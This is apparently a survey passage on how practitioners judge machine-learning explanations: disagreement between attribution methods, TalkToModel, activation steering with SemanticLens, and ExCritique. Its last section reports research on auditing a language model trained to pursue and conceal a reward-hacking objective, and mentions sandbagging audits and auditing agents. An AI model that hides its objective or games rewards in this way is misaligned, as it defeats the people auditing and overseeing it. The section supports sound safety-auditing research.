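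How well a region agrees with people's marks is also different from how much it matters to the model. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) reports a test on a model that recognises how a photograph is composed, for example along a diagonal. Deleting the regions people had marked affected the model's output much more than deleting random regions of the same size, so the marked regions did matter to the model. But deleting the area under masks that covered too much, or even the whole picture, sometimes had a larger effect, although these masks agreed less with people's marks. Sun and colleagues likewise recommend checking whether the highlighted region is enough for a correct prediction, and whether removing it spoils the prediction. They know of no single measure that combines these checks with agreement between the map and human marks.

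Sometimes people can't say which part of an image a classifier should use. Gila woodpeckers nest in cacti, so an experienced birdwatcher might take a cactus as a reasonable clue. The clue would often help in an app for desert walkers but could mislead in a zoo. An engineer who marks the cactus as irrelevant is making a decision about where people will use the model.

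## When explanation methods disagree: practitioners' reports turned into measures

In most of the studies so far, participants worked with one explanation method at a time, but practitioners often run several on the same prediction, and the results can conflict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked data scientists what they consider a conflict, turned the answers into six measures, and used these to compare popular methods.

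The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for half an hour each. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to understand a prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The researchers had chosen people who regularly use explanation tools, so the figures do not describe data scientists in general.

| What they compare | People (of 25) | Resulting measure |
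|---|---|---|
| Which features are at the top, usually the first 5 to 10 | 21 | Feature agreement |
| Whether a feature pushes the prediction up or down | 19 | Sign agreement |
| The order of the top features | 18 | Rank agreement |
| The order of particular features, such as salary and credit score | 16 | Rank correlation, pairwise rank agreement |

A sixth measure, signed rank agreement, combines the first three. None of the measures uses the size of the scores, because 24 of the 25 participants said that sizes from different methods are not comparable. For example, LIME reports the weights of a simple model, while SHAP divides the prediction among the features. But participants expected the methods to agree on which features matter most and in what order.

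### Six measures and an example

Let T_A and T_B be the sets of k features with the largest scores in explanations A and B, ignoring plus and minus signs. Then

feature agreement = |T_A ∩ T_B| / k

The next three measures also divide by k, but count only some of the shared features. Rank agreement counts those with the same rank in both explanations, sign agreement counts those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts those with the same rank and sign.

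For the last two measures, the user chooses n features of interest. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of these features that both explanations put in the same order. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient,

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

One interviewee had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan, and another in which it counted against refusal. Suppose that two methods explain such a refusal as follows, with positive scores pushing towards refusal:

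| Feature | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | +0.40 | 1 | −2.0 | 1 |
| Income | −0.25 | 2 | −0.9 | 3 |
| Credit score | +0.15 | 3 | +1.4 | 2 |
| Years in job | −0.05 | 4 | −0.3 | 4 |

Both methods have the same top three features, so feature agreement is 3/3. Only bankruptcy has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Income and credit score have matching signs, so sign agreement is 2/3. No feature matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. For the top two, the methods share only bankruptcy, so feature agreement and rank agreement are both 1/2, while sign agreement and signed rank agreement are both 0.

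Over all four features, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / 60 = 0.8, and five of the six feature pairs are in the same order (0.83). The explanations are close by these two measures, although they rank different features first. A practitioner therefore has to decide which kind of conflict matters before judging whether two methods agree.

### What the tests found

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and four gradient-based methods. One of the four, Gradient, was the simplest method in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. The other three are SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input; Gradient×Input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value; and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

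The first dataset, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, and the models predict whether a commercial program rated a defendant as likely to reoffend. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher than most other measures, partly because the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71.

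Disagreement was generally stronger on the German Credit data, which has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. It was also strong for a model that sorts news texts by topic, using each word as a feature. For the top 11 words, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. This measure is strict because one extra word at the top of a list shifts every word below it and can reduce the score to zero. Texts had about 44 words on average, so random rankings would score about 0.02. Gradient and Gradient×Input shared 61% of their top words, compared with 25% expected by chance.

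For photographs, agreement between methods depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments, such as an object or the background, and had a rank correlation of 0.90. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. A picture usually has few segments and thousands of pixels, so these figures are weak evidence about which family of methods is more reliable.

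### Conflicts without an error

On COMPAS, two pairs of methods consistently agreed: Gradient with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a lender calculates

refusal score = 0.5 × missed payments + 0.02 × age

and that an applicant aged 60 has missed two payments. Gradient gives missed payments 0.5 and age 0.02, so missed payments come first. Gradient×Input gives them 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and 0.02 × 60 = 1.2, so age comes first. SmoothGrad gives the same result as Gradient because the slope is the same everywhere, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same result as Gradient×Input.

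All four results are correct. The first pair of methods measures how much the score would change with one more missed payment or one more year of age. The second pair measures how much each feature adds to the score compared with a value of zero. Because the two pairs measure different things, the interviewees were right that the sizes of such explanation scores are not comparable, but they could not count on the rankings to match either.

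Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement for neural networks than for logistic regression, a much simpler model. They suggest that the true explanation of a complex model may be harder to produce. This may be part of the reason, but in the lending example the methods conflict even though the model is a single line and no method made a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when methods are meant to compute the same quantity. If such methods disagree, at least one of them has probably estimated it badly.

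### How people choose between explanations

In an online study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people to choose between conflicting explanations. Thirteen were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers and twelve worked in industry. Each saw five pairs of bar charts, with each pair showing two methods' explanations of the same COMPAS prediction. Participants rated how much the charts agreed and, if they saw any disagreement, said which one they would rely on.

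For each pair of methods, the researchers picked the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated most strongly. Participants still said in 68% of their answers that the charts mostly or completely disagreed. Rank correlation does not account for signs, which the charts showed in red and blue, so participants may have noticed conflicts that it does not measure.

When participants saw a disagreement, they answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. Some wanted more information or an expert's opinion, and others did not know which method to trust. KernelSHAP was the favourite, chosen in 66.7% of the conflicts in which it appeared, and Gradient×Input came last with 7.0%. The reasons differed by method:

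| Method chosen | Most common reasons |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Suits data in tables (36%), familiar (25%), a better algorithm (14%) |
| LIME | Suits data in tables (54%), familiar or easy to interpret (15%) |
| SmoothGrad | What the chart showed (58%), a newer or better paper (33%) |
| Integrated Gradients | A better paper (86%) |

Across all methods, 33% of the reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and 32% concerned how well the explanation matched the participant's intuition. Intuition is a poor guide to what a model does. An accurate explanation of the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would have seemed wrong to any physician, while an inaccurate one might have seemed sensible.

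Some of the other reasons are sounder than they seem. For example, some participants preferred LIME or SHAP because the data was tabular. There is a case for avoiding gradient methods with such data, since a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which means little for a yes-or-no feature. But these participants commonly gave no further reason for their preference. They also could not test the explanations, because they saw only charts and had no access to the model. The study therefore shows what people rely on when they cannot check an explanation, and it could not score their choices because there was no known right answer.

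Participants' answers about their own work partly fill this gap. Of the 19 people who answered, 14 had encountered disagreement between explanation methods in their work. Seven of the 14 used personal rules, such as choosing the method with the best-documented software, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two would measure how faithful each explanation was to the model. The paper's conclusion that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no solution is based on 12 of these 14 people. In the abstract of the journal version, Krishna et al. (2024) say more cautiously that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics".

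### Why agreement is not enough

A practitioner might decide to trust an explanation whenever two methods agree on it. But both methods can miss the same thing. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, give the example of a model with four features,

f(x) = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

where x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x₁ is zero on average. When x₂ is +1, raising x₁ by one unit raises the output by 3, and when x₂ is −1, it lowers the output by 3. Two methods that measure what x₁ contributes by itself, averaged over the other features, both give it a score of zero. They agree even though they treat correlated features differently. Zero is the right average, but a reader who concludes that the model ignores x₁ would be wrong.

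Explanation methods can also agree because they share a design. Gradient and SmoothGrad are so similar that their agreement adds little evidence beyond what either provides alone. Guided Backprop and its relatives produce maps that hardly depend on a network's upper layers, so they could agree closely with each other while reflecting little of what the model had learned.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful means comparing it with the model's behaviour, for example by changing the features the explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the prediction changes. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that existing tests check different things. Some randomise the model's weights, some disturb the input, and others retrain the model without certain features, so a method can pass one test and fail another. The workshop paper *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* examines this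 disagreement between metrics for tabular data and notes that users still don't know how to proceed, despite the many metrics available.

### Explanations as a conversation

In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people they call practitioners, who used explanation methods in healthcare and policy. Fourteen were doctors who also did research and 12 were policy researchers, and building models was not their main work. All had used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method.

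Everyone liked getting some insight into complex models. The main complaints were that users could not converse with an explanation (25 of 26), could not follow up on it (24), and did not know how accurate it was (24). One interviewee worried about using an incorrect explanation and about ignoring a correct one. When asked what a conversational system should do, 24 wanted it to remove the need to write commands, 24 wanted it to state how accurate each explanation was, and 17 wanted it to choose the explanation method.

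If the last of these wishes were met, users would no longer choose between conflicting methods themselves. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) built such a system, described in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. A user might ask how important body mass index is for patients over thirty. A language model translates the question into a short command, and the system runs the command on the data and the model being explained, then puts the result into prewritten sentences. The language model therefore cannot invent the figures, though it can mistranslate the question.

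To choose an explanation, TalkToModel computes one with KernelSHAP and four with different settings of LIME. It adds small random changes to the features that each explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction moves:

faithfulness = Σ (average of |f(x) − f(x with its top k features disturbed)|)

The sum runs over k from 1 to half the number of features, and the system selects the explanation with the highest total. When totals are nearly equal, it chooses the explanation that changes less when the input changes slightly.

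This is more principled than choosing a favourite method, but it favours one meaning of importance. In the lending example, a small change to missed payments would move the score far more than the same change to age. The test would therefore score Gradient's ranking higher than Gradient×Input's, although both are correct. Users who do not request a particular method get the system's choice and may not realise that another method would have given a different ranking.

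Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard on a model that predicts diabetes. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in the field. Each answered five multiple-choice questions with each system, in random order.

| Group and system | Questions answered | Correct among those answered |
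|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning group, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| Machine learning group, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |

The median time per question fell from 158.8 to 76.3 seconds. This is a large difference, but the questions mostly tested how well participants could look things up. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Participants did not have to find a fault in the model or decide whether an explanation was right.

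Almost half of the errors participants made with the dashboard were on two questions about the top features for single predictions. Slack and colleagues attribute these errors to the number of steps needed to reach the answer. Some could also reflect disagreement between explanation methods, if the dashboard ranked features differently from the explanation TalkToModel chose.

The language model was a weak point in separate tests. It translated between 64% and 77% of reworded questions exactly, depending on the dataset, and between 24% and 51% of those that combined commands in new ways. In the user study, the system failed to resolve only six of more than 1,000 messages. But a mistranslated question can still get a fluent answer, so this count may miss some misunderstandings. Current language models would probably mistranslate fewer questions.

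Most of the machine learning group found TalkToModel easier to use than the dashboard, but only seven of the 13 said they would be more likely to use it in future. One said they would almost always rather look at the data themselves. The experts in Naqvi and colleagues' study also preferred their own code to ready-made explanations. Slack and colleagues suggest adding displays of the raw data for such users.

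### How people check explanations now

The 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues shows that many people still rely on reputation and expectation. Of its 43 respondents, nine used only models that people can read directly. The figures below cover the other 34, who used post-hoc methods. Respondents could give several answers.

| How they checked that explanations were correct | Share |
|---|---|
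| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched expectations | 14.7% |
| Did not check, and were unsure | 8.8% |

Respondents most often chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented (52.9%) or popular (47.1%). Fewer cited rigorous research (29.4%), and 23.5% had not known which method to choose. A larger share used a metric than in 2022, when two in fourteen mentioned one, but the earlier question was about resolving conflicts, and both samples are small. Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard worked on both surveys, the interviews with doctors and policy researchers, and TalkToModel, so these results do not come from independent groups.

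Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge can reveal a fault in the model, but it cannot show whether the explanation is faithful. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) conclude from a study of clinicians that differences between explanations are not a problem in themselves, as long as they all fit clinicians' reasoning. Judging explanations by that fit may help clinicians accept a tool, but in debugging it would favour explanations that hide faults like the one involving asthma.

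### Attempts to resolve the conflict

Practitioners can find out why two methods disagree before choosing between them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a short protocol that first checks whether both methods explain the same output with the same features, then compares how they estimate the output when some features are unknown. In the lending example, these checks would show a practitioner that the methods measure different things, and the practitioner could then choose the one that measures what matters for the task.

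Herbinger and colleagues instead divide the data into regions where the methods agree. They trace disagreement to features that affect each other's influence and to features that are correlated. In their example, splitting the data by x₂ removes the first cause. The contribution of x₁ is then always 3x₁ where x₂ is +1 and −3x₁ where x₂ is −1, so methods that had given different scores now give the same one. The split also reveals the effect of x₁, which had averaged to zero across the full data.

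They tested this on models of hourly bicycle rentals. The software split the data into regions by hour and by whether it was a working day, because demand peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. With up to eight regions, 2% to 16% of the original disagreement remained, depending on the model and the methods compared. When effects change gradually, the method may need many regions, which leaves a practitioner with many explanations to read instead of one. The experiments measured agreement between methods and did not test whether people understood the models better.

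A simpler way to handle disagreement is to combine the explanations into one. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) investigates whether combining explanations from several models makes them more trustworthy. But if two methods answer different questions, their average may answer neither, and a combined score hides the disagreement from the reader.

The choice of method also affects whatever people build on the explanations. *CFIRE* (2025) presents software that turns many local explanations into general rules about a model, and the rules differed with each local method tried. Even with a single method, some uncertainty remains. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models of different types that make the same predictions but receive different attributions, so a practitioner who switches between them could see the explanation change.

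*XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model and presents a visual tool for comparing rule-based and attribution-based explanations. This suits practitioners who want to investigate, but they still need to know what each method measures. Otherwise, they might take the conflict over missed payments and age as a sign that something is wrong with the lending model.

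## From looking to intervening: practitioners debug a model by steering its internal components

Most of the tools described so far show practitioners an explanation and leave them to judge whether it is right. Activation steering lets them weaken or strengthen one internal component of a model while it processes an image and see whether the prediction changes. They can test a suspected cause almost at once, without the hours of retraining that DeepFuse needed after users marked images. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight practitioners such a tool and studied how they reasoned with it.

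### Components and their labels

A neural network turns an image into lists of numbers, one layer after another. Each number is the activation of a neuron, the simplest kind of internal component, and a high activation usually means that the image contains a pattern the neuron responds to. Many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a layer's list of numbers as a sum of many components, few of which are active for any one image:

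x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b + error

Here x is the list for one image, aⱼ is the activation of component j, vⱼ is the pattern of numbers that this component contributes, and b is a constant. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained such networks with 30,000 components, at most 64 of them active at a time. They applied these networks to CLIP, a widely used model that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with the name of each class and picks the closest.

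A component has only a number at first. SemanticLens, a web tool from the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI, gives it a readable name. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe the method. The software finds the images that activate the component most strongly, and a second CLIP model turns them into lists of numbers, which the software averages. It then compares this average with every label in a prepared list:

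score of a label = similarity to the label − similarity to an empty text

The label with the highest score becomes the component's name. If the images that activate the component most strongly show street signs, book covers and printed T-shirts, the name might be "text". The method can only assign labels from its list. In one image classifier, some components that helped to recognise oxen matched no label, and the researchers had to look at the example images to find that they responded to palm trees and watermarks.

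### Scaling one component

SemanticLens ranks the components by their attribution scores for the prediction. The user can then move a slider m between −1 and +1, which changes a component's activation from a to

a′ = a(1 + m)

At −1 the component is switched off, at 0 it stays as it was, and at +1 its activation doubles.

Suppose a photograph shows a banana with a note on it that reads "zebra", and the model has only two classes, banana and zebra. A text component has an activation of 4.0, and each unit of activation adds 0.6 to the zebra score. A fruit component has an activation of 2.0, and each unit adds 1.0 to the banana score. Everything else adds 0.5 to the zebra score. The probability of zebra is 1 / (1 + e^(banana score − zebra score)).

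| Setting | Zebra score | Banana score | Probability of zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.9 | 2.0 | 71% |
| Text component halved (m = −0.5) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 43% |
| Text component off (m = −1) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 18% |
| Fruit component doubled (m = +1) | 2.9 | 4.0 | 25% |

The text component's attribution to the zebra score is 4.0 × 0.6 = 2.4, and the score falls by the same amount when the user switches the component off. In CLIP, the attribution can differ from the actual change in the score, because the model rescales the whole list before comparing it with the class names. Steering shows the actual change. But the slider multiplies the activation, so it has no effect on a component whose activation is zero, and users can't add a concept that was inactive for the image.

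### Eight practitioners and two known faults

The eight participants were machine learning researchers and engineers who worked on subjects such as image and language models, weather and time series. Their experience with explanation methods ranged from none to extensive, and only one had tried activation steering. Each session lasted about 40 minutes. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their background, worked on two debugging tasks while thinking aloud, and gave their impressions in a second questionnaire.

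In the first task, written words in the picture caused CLIP to choose the wrong class. In the second, CLIP assigned people to occupations, and replacing a man with a woman shifted the prediction towards a lower-status job. Each task had two pictures, with the true label beside them. Participants first had only the attributions, component names and example images. The researchers switched on the sliders once participants had a hypothesis or stopped making progress.

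| Outcome | Written words | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the component responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

(The paper's own table gives 1.3 attempts for the second task, but its figures for individual participants average 1.5, as the text also states.)

Labarta and colleagues report that participants moved from looking for associations to testing causes. With attributions alone, all eight linked components to predictions. With the sliders, all eight completed at least one causal test, and six stated a hypothesis beforehand. One said the prediction should change to "CEO" if a certain concept counted for less, then reduced that concept's influence and saw this happen.

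Part of this shift follows from the study's design, because participants could not test causes until they had the sliders. They also seem to have thought about causes before then. In the first phase, one said the error was "probably because the text was recognized". The researchers quote this as an example of reasoning about associations, but it is a hypothesis about a cause. Steering clearly let participants check such ideas, but the interviews are weaker evidence that it changed how they think.

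### What a corrected label shows

The researchers scored success against known faults, which makes the results easier to interpret than those of many interview studies. But participants could see the true label, so they could move sliders until the prediction matched it. One person corrected the prediction in the first task on the fourth attempt without recognising the fault or the component behind it. Labarta and colleagues see this as a sign that steering supports discovery, but it also shows that a correct label is poor evidence that a participant has diagnosed the fault.

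Seven participants switched off suspect components, by far the most common strategy. If the label became correct, they concluded that the component had caused the error. Two participants strengthened components for the right answer, such as those for bananas. In the worked example, doubling the fruit component also corrects the label, but it doesn't change the influence of the written word. To test whether text alone can cause the error, a practitioner would have to strengthen the text component in a correctly labelled picture and see whether the label becomes wrong.

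Labarta and colleagues suspect that the interface encouraged people to switch components off, because it ranked the components by their contribution to the wrong prediction. A second list for the true class would make it easier to see what the model had failed to use.

Steering also changed participants' reasons for trusting the explanations. Before steering, the two who expressed strong trust said the explanations were plausible and consistent. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. This is a better reason than plausibility, which had led many data scientists in the census survey to accept scrambled charts. Three participants wanted further evidence before trusting the method, such as results on a full test set.

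But every participant ended both tasks successfully. To learn whether steering helps people trust the right explanations, researchers would have to include some explanations with wrong component names and see whether participants notice. A changed prediction proves that the component affects the output for that picture, but not that the component is named correctly.

Four participants found the names confusing, while seven valued the example images. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this preference in *From Activation to Intervention*. They gave a language model an explanation of a component and asked which of two new images activated the component more strongly. On pictures of birds and cars, the model was right 59–63% of the time with a written description and 61–67% with images that strongly activated the component, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding images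 with low activation raised this to 68–73%, and adding pictures reconstructed after steering raised it by another one or two percentage points. People might do better or worse than the language model, but a short label evidently leaves out a lot of useful information about a component.

The slider also caused confusion. Only one participant understood that it multiplies an activation. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and one thought it fine-tuned the model. Someone with either belief could wrongly conclude that they had repaired the model, when the change applies only to the prediction on the screen.

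### Side effects and other pictures

Seven participants named at least one risk. Three feared that changing one component might affect others, and three stressed that a correction for one picture may not work for the next. Two warned that too much steering could make the model worse overall. One asked for a global score that would show how much a local correction harms performance elsewhere.

Research on language models suggests that the side effects of steering are a real problem. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards behaviours such as thoroughness and measured 67 behaviours each time. On average, steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The typical change was a modest 0.20–0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Before any steering, Ong and colleagues could also correctly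 predict in 68–78% of cases whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. A similar forecast for image models would partly provide the global score that the participant wanted.

Testing one component at a time can also miss effects that several produce together. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports three components in a language model that could substitute for one another. Suppressing one left unrelated control tasks intact, but suppressing all three reduced the answers to placeholder text. A practitioner who switches off one component and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the model does not use the concept.

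Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, who developed SemanticLens, found evidence that supports the worry about other pictures. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer of a skin cancer classifier because those neurons responded to irrelevant features such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose slightly, but adding a red tint still cut accuracy on harmless lesions by over 20%. Only retraining the model on pictures with added artefacts made it much less sensitive to them. By contrast, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues made CLIP more resistant to misleading written words across whole datasets by suppressing selected components (*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, 2025). So a correction can generalise, but practitioners have to test it on many pictures. In the gender task, for instance, switching off a "woman" component may change "nurse"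 to "doctor" for a female doctor, but it might do the same for a female nurse.

The interviews cannot show how much steering helped. Every participant used attributions first and steering second, so practice and familiarity with the pictures also helped them in the second phase. The text task always came before the gender task, which may explain why the gender task took fewer attempts. A comparison with a group that continued using attributions alone for the same length of time would have separated the effect of steering from that of practice.

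The faults were also easy to see in the pictures, and every participant corrected both, so the tasks could not show whether the tool was good or mediocre. One participant asked for a case they "genuinely could not figure out on their own". The study had only eight participants, and SemanticLens's developers were among the researchers, so it is best read as a description of how people use steering. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

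### Judging explanations that models write

Many newer models explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and practitioners may have thousands of these explanations to check. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine people about this task: five research scientists at large technology companies, two doctoral students and two professors. Three had never judged explanations directly and drew on related tasks, such as evaluating translations.

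Interviewees in industry almost always used automated judges because they rarely had time to collect human ratings. One professor typically had people rate a small sample and compared their ratings with the automated scores. Interviewees did not agree on a single definition of a good explanation, though five named factual accuracy as a useful measure. Interviewees also had trouble interpreting the scores and knowing whether to believe them. One admitted that his team usually looked at a sample of examples, which was "not very satisfactory". Several wanted to see the distribution of scores before opening individual examples.

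Hossain and colleagues built ExCritique, a design probe for models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. It displays three scores between 0 and 1 for each explanation:

- Visual fidelity = claims that a second model confirms from the picture / all claims checked
- Contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all answers
- Concept attribution = relevant visual concepts mentioned / all relevant visual concepts

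In one example, a model answered that the relationship between a cow and a sheep was "symbiotic", but the correct answer was "competitive". Its explanation mentioned both animals, so it scored 1.0 for concept attribution. To calculate contrastiveness, software hid the answer words and estimated how strongly the remaining text supported each option. The estimates were 0.915 for symbiotic, 0.995 for competitive, and almost zero for the others. The contrastiveness score was therefore 0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995) = 0.479, which means the explanation supported "competitive" slightly more than the model's own answer.

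The interface shows the distribution of each score and a map that places similar examples close together. Users can select a range for each score or view only wrong answers. They can then open an example to see which claims the second model checked and which concepts it found. These functions follow the interviewees' requests fairly closely.

Hossain and colleagues gave each of 16 participants, mostly doctoral students, ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-like display of the same information. They varied the order of the interfaces and the datasets, whereas Labarta and colleagues had not varied the order of their phases. Participants flagged an average of 2.44 examples with ExCritique and 1.69 with the simpler display (p = 0.04), but they did not open significantly more examples with ExCritique. Nobody checked whether the flagged problems were real, so the higher count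 could include more false alarms.

Participants also found faults in the scores. Several noticed that hiding the answer words could remove the evidence too. In one case, a model explained why a shirt was white, and removing the colour words left the software little to judge. Others objected that concept attribution gave irrelevant details as much weight as important ones. Participants could raise these objections because ExCritique showed how each score came about, but they did not rate it significantly better than the spreadsheet for transparency.

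### Testing a model and grading a text

ExCritique scores an explanation by comparing it with the picture and the possible answers, but it doesn't test what led the model to its answer. The models in the study chose an answer and then wrote an explanation for it, so the explanation could be accurate and persuasive even if the model had relied on something else.

Suppose a picture shows a banana with a note that reads "banana", and the model answers correctly because of the note. If its explanation describes a curved yellow fruit, all three scores could still be high. Covering the note or switching off the text component could show that the model relied on the word. But a practitioner who sees a sensible explanation has no reason to try this, and the same is true of a saliency map that highlights a plausible region.

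Grading the text is still worthwhile, because a false claim can mislead a reader whatever went on inside the model. It also works for models whose internal components practitioners can't access, and it can cover thousands of answers, whereas SemanticLens users examine one picture at a time. A team with access to the model could use the scores to pick suspicious answers and test a few by steering. Testing only those would miss cases like the banana with the correct note, so the team should also test some answers whose explanations scored well.

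## Teams of researchers audit a language model with a hidden objective

In the steering study, participants knew which prediction was wrong and could see the correct label. People who audit a language model before its release usually have no known error to start from. They have to find out whether training has given the model an aim that nobody intended, even though it may behave well in nearly every conversation. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied this problem through a game. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective they had chosen, and four teams of researchers tried to find it without being told what it was.

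The objective was a form of reward hacking. Developers often train language models with a score that stands in for what users want, and a model that hacks the reward does whatever raises the score, whether or not it helps the user. The resulting behaviors can look like harmless habits, such as recommending bottled water too often, and an auditor who notices several still has to work out what connects them. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to conceal its objective, so auditors could not discover it simply by asking the model.

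Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later project that repeats such audits on many models.

### Three ways to look for an objective

One way to look for a hidden objective is to use a sparse autoencoder, the extra network that SemanticLens uses to split an image model's activations into components. In a language model, the autoencoder splits the activations at each word or part of a word. The components are usually called features, and they are labeled based on the texts that activate them most. An auditor can search the labels for a suspicious topic, or give the model ordinary prompts and see which features activate. A feature for AI regulation that activates during a conversation about cooking would be worth investigating.

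However, the features are a fixed set, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that such a set can have unpredictable gaps in coverage. An auditor may find nothing because no feature matches the objective. Someone also has to interpret the example texts, which can be difficult.

In behavioural testing, the auditor tries many prompts and looks for odd answers, without needing access to the model's internals. Marks and colleagues introduced a less obvious version, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide its objective as an assistant may reveal it when writing in another role.

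The auditor can also search the training data, if the developer provides it. Semantic search finds documents by meaning, so a search for "answers that please the grader" could return a relevant document that contains none of those words.

### How much four teams can show

If three out of four teams succeed, people can find a concealed objective, but how often they would is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The evidence for comparing tools is even weaker. If the only team that fails is also the only one without a certain tool, that pattern would arise by chance one time in four even if the tool were useless. Teams also differ in skill and in how they combine tools.

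The exercise included no models without a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often auditors would wrongly report one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included models that had not been trained to hide their abilities in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Their single human team could not reliably tell these from models that had, though the researchers caution that one team cannot provide detection rates.

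Running the exercise again with more people is hard. Nobody can take part twice, because they know the answer after the first time, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics.

### Agents repeat the audit

Bricken and colleagues gave the same audit to AI agents because agents can restart from the same point as often as researchers like. Their investigator agent could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. It found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was that it fixated on early hypotheses, much as some participants in the bird study settled on a cause after a few pictures.

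When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance, at least one of them would succeed in

1 − 0.87¹⁰ = 75%

of cases. A correct finding somewhere in the pile is not enough, though, because the combining step also has to recognise it among the wrong ones.

Bricken and colleagues report that interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. Behavioural testing served partly as a check. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model. The agent's runs give better evidence about tools than four human teams can, but the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on other games. The agents also sometimes lost track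 of a long investigation in ways that a person wouldn't, so they are an imperfect guide to which tools would help human auditors.

Training data may matter less when the explanations are richer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that describes activations in sentences. One copy of the language model turns an activation h into text, and a second copy turns the text back into an activation ĥ. The two copies learn together to minimise the reconstruction error, the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the result as

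variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. Agents that used these descriptions on Marks and colleagues' model found the root cause of its behaviour more effectively than agents with other tools, and could do so without the training data.

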